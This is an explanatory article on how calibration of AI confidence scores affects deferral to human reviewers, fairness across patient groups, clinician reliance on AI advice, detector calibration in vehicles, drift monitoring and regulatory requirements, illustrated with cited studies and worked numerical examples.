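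## What happens when confidence decides whether a person reviews a case

A calibration gap does harm when someone acts on the confidence score. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans a month through a network. The network reports its result when its confidence is at least 95%, and a radiologist reads the rest. The network's confidence is calibrated for group A but too high for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
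|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Deferred to the radiologist | 1,800 (20%) | 400 (40%) | 2,200 (22%) |
| Handled by the network | 7,200 | 600 | 7,800 |
| Average confidence on those | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on those | 98% | 88% | 97.2% |
| Errors let through | 144 | 72 | 216 |

Group B accounts for a tenth of the scans but a third of the errors that nobody reviews. Its patients also have to wait for a radiologist twice as often as other patients. Yet the overall calibration gap on the automated scans is less than one percentage point. Lowering group B's confidence scores to match its accuracy would prevent many of the errors, but even more of its patients would have to wait for a radiologist.

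### When deferral widens the gap between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this kind of system on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, the network could learn a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed yet.

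As the networks deferred more cases, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often benefited less. On celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell because the network was more likely to be wrong about it when more confident. On three datasets, the group's accuracy rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others. On pairs of sentences, deferring half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

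To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the network's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the system defers every case between −1 and 1:

| Accuracy before deferral | Answered, per 1,000 cases | Errors let through | Accuracy on answered cases |
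|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 523 | 23 | 96% |
| 60% | 333 | 105 | 68% |
| 40% | 333 | 228 | 32% |

The same threshold helps the first group most and makes the third group's answers less reliable. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric curves, deferral raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Calibration within each group would prevent the worst of these losses, since answers above a 90% threshold would then be right at least 90% of the time in every group, but it would not make the groups' deferral rates equal.

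Jones and colleagues had more success by changing the training. They used a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, which gave the groups similar accuracy before any deferral. Deferring cases then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, which many developers don't have.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, looked for a fix in the confidence score. They tested three pretrained networks that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They measured confidence as the difference between the two highest logits and set the threshold so that the networks answered about 80% of cases. On photographs of birds, the networks answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the least-served group than on average. Swapping the backgrounds changed the score, so a water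 background could lower the score for a landbird.

Using only the highest logit reduced this difference to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate on answered cases by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared this method with adding random noise to the original score, since a completely random score would defer every group equally. For one of the three networks, adding noise did at least as well on the second dataset. Developers who report more equal deferral rates should also compare their method with adding noise.

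Deferral rates are sometimes similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will answer questions, with a target of deferring 20% of cases. The models deferred 19% to 22% of cases for every recorded gender. The rates varied by age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

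### What the reviewer receives

Deferral helps only if people do better than the network on the cases it passes to them, and there is some evidence that they can. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared doctors with a network that checks chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. On the 21% of images where the network was uncertain, doctors were right 70% of the time and the network 60%. On the 6% where doctors were uncertain, the network was right 79% of the time and doctors 63%.

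A network that refers its less confident cases to a person may still miss many diagnoses among the cases it keeps. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested deferral on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of the training images. Keeping only the quarter of images on which the network was most confident raised accuracy from 68% to 85%, but most of the gain came from recognizing normal images. The network still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept. A hospital could use such a system to set aside some normal images, but would be unwise to take 85% accuracy as evidence that it finds disease.

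When a network defers its low-confidence cases to a doctor, rare diseases make up a larger share of the deferred cases than of all cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained a network on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a collapsed lung. At a confidence threshold that deferred about a tenth of all images, the network deferred 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If 10,000 new X-rays had the same proportions, a doctor would review about 1,000 images, including about 155 with a collapsed lung, and the network would handle the other 166 collapsed-lung cases alone.

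This concentration is partly what a hospital would want, but Pesenti and colleagues found that the mix of cases can affect reviewers' accuracy. They asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without feedback. Participants recognized 62% of the smooth galaxies when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were. One explanation is that people expect a balanced mix and start to doubt a long run of identical answers.

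Airport screeners and mammogram readers make the opposite mistake: they miss targets because the targets are rare. The galaxy study used untrained volunteers, so it is weak evidence about which mistake a radiologist would make. It is better evidence against the common design assumption that a reviewer is equally accurate whichever cases the system defers. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks do not test fairness, deferral and workload together.

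### Telling people how reliable the system is

Many systems leave every decision to a person and show the confidence as advice. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this with 272 people recruited online. Participants read short profiles and guessed whether each person earned more than $80,000. They made 10 practice guesses and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles.

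| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after being told that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. Behzad and colleagues produced the figures for similar people by training a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes and reporting how often the AI was right within each branch.

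The researchers had also chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that it was overconfident in four and appropriately unsure in the other four. People who saw the AI's confidence, or its accuracy on similar people, were less likely to follow its mistakes when it was unsure and more likely to follow them when it was overconfident than people who saw only its answer. Both kinds of information made people rely on the AI more selectively, so their usefulness depended on how well calibrated they were.

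*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same experiment to recommend that medical systems report their accuracy on similar past cases, and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results are less favourable. People who saw accuracy on similar cases followed overconfident mistakes slightly less often than people who saw plain confidence, but the difference was not significant, and they still followed these mistakes more often than people who saw neither. People who saw accuracy on similar cases also scored slightly lower on average than those who saw plain confidence.

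*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives the idea some support. Its three tasks, with 225 participants in total, showed that telling people how an AI performs on particular kinds of case can raise accuracy. The descriptions helped people spot the AI's failures and led them to rely on it more where it was better than they were. Neither study tested clinicians.

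### Trials with clinicians

Results with clinicians are mixed. In the most informative study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and extra information about the patient for others. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the researchers had told the radiologists that the AI's scores were well calibrated, but many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments.

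Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own. Suppose half of the patients imaged have the disease, and a radiologist and a network each put one patient's chance of disease at 80% because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and get 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because both estimates rest on the same evidence. Radiologists could make this mistake even if the network were perfectly calibrated.

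A radiologist's own calibration may also affect how much AI helps. In a reanalysis of public data on chest X-ray readings, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that AI helped more when radiologists were less accurate without it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, it helped more when their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

In other experiments, people relied too much on wrong advice. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

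Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers. False alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, wrong classifications by an AI influenced most physicians' treatment decisions, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

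Researchers planted the errors in these experiments, so the results show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would encounter it. These results and the finding that radiologists ignored good predictions suggest that a hospital cannot count on reviewers to correct for a score's faults or to make full use of a good score.

Showing clinicians a model's uncertainty has not clearly helped them catch its errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with uncertainty scores shown, and agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians who saw uncertainty information trusted the system more and took 39 seconds per case instead of 45. The added trust and speed are benefits only if the physicians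 caught as many errors as before. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an AI assistant for kidney and pregnancy care, which significantly raised clinicians' confidence in their decisions but not their accuracy.

Whether AI advice seems to help can also depend on who decides the correct answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in knee X-rays. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. But the AI had learned from labels in the same database, so students could be marked right for copying its mistakes. A panel of radiologists judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be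 due to chance.

Some developers prefer to hide doubtful predictions rather than rely on people to discount them. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency-department records from two hospitals. When the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding its least reliable predictions gave better results than clinicians working alone, and the results were no less fair. When the clinicians were better, their results alone were at least as fair as those with the AI's help. The simulated clinicians accepted every warning about older or sicker patients and one in five of the other warnings, so the result needs testing with real clinicians.

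### Detectors in cars and aircraft

An object detector draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence. Engineers usually count a detection as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box by enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The measured calibration depends on how much overlap is required. Suppose that of 1,000 boxes with the right class and 90% confidence, 900 overlap the true box by at least 50% and 650 by at least 75%. The calibration gap is zero if the required overlap is 50% and 25 points if it is 75%.

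The same error in pixels matters most for small and distant objects. If a box is 2 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 96% for a pedestrian 100 pixels wide but 67% for one 10 pixels wide. Such errors can also affect braking. If a camera system judges distance from height, a box 2 pixels too tall would make it place a pedestrian who is 50 metres away and 20 pixels tall at about 45 metres.

A detector used to control braking or steering needs calibrated ranges for object position. If it gives a 90% range for each edge of a bounding box, the true edge should fall within that range 90% of the time. Developers should check this separately by object size, distance and weather, because large, near objects in clear daylight can dominate an overall average.

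Even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss a pedestrian. It then draws no box and reports no confidence score, so a rule to rely on other sensors when confidence is low never applies. Missed objects need a separate measure, such as the share of pedestrians detected at each distance.

### Watching for drift after release

Calibration can drift after release as patients, equipment and treatments change. Comparing scores with outcomes can reveal this drift, but outcomes may arrive late. For example, a hospital has to wait a year to check a prediction of death within a year.

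Deferral creates another problem, because radiologists label only the cases they read. In the opening example, all 216 errors are in scans that no radiologist reads. An audit of 100 randomly chosen automated scans would find about three errors, compared with the two that the network's confidence implies, and that difference is too small to be evidence of a problem. Only about eight of the 100 scans would come from group B. An audit of 100 automated scans from group B alone would find about 12 errors instead of the expected two.

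Some methods try to estimate accuracy on new cases without any labels by averaging the network's confidence on those cases. Li and colleagues use their class-specific temperatures to do this. They also estimate other measures, such as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that a network detects.

Suppose a network flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays, with an average disease probability of 60%, and gives the other 900 an average of 2%. By those probabilities, it should detect 60 patients with the disease and miss 18, for a sensitivity of 77%. But if 4% of the unflagged patients have the disease, the network misses 36 and its sensitivity is 63%, so an error of two percentage points in the low scores makes the estimate 14 points too high.

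Li and colleagues tested their approach on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, and reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification. They focused on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. The estimates depend on the calibration carrying over to new data, which can fail, as it did with the unseen subtypes discussed earlier. Accuracy on those subtypes fell by about 28 points and average confidence by about 10, so a monitor based on confidence alone would have shown roughly a third of the drop in accuracy. Such a monitor can give an early warning, but it cannot replace a regular sample of labelled cases.

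### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with later start dates for its requirements on high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article does not require calibration, so a system could meet the accuracy requirement while giving misleading confidence scores. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

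In its nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends reporting performance in relevant subgroups and planning for monitoring after release. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is also nonbinding, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to check that its inputs stay within them.

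Discrimination law may apply to the confidence threshold. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes British law on systems that advise a human decision-maker, using loans and predictions of reoffending as examples. If a lender hides uncertain predictions from its staff, applicants from groups with sparse credit records will more often get a slower decision without the AI's help. This could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even if the lender's rule never mentions ethnicity. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. They consider this easier to defend in law but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

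A threshold can also hide deliberate exclusion. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could cite uncertainty as a reason to defer people it does not want to serve. To detect either problem, a regulator would need records of how often each group is deferred, how long its members wait, and what reviewers decide.
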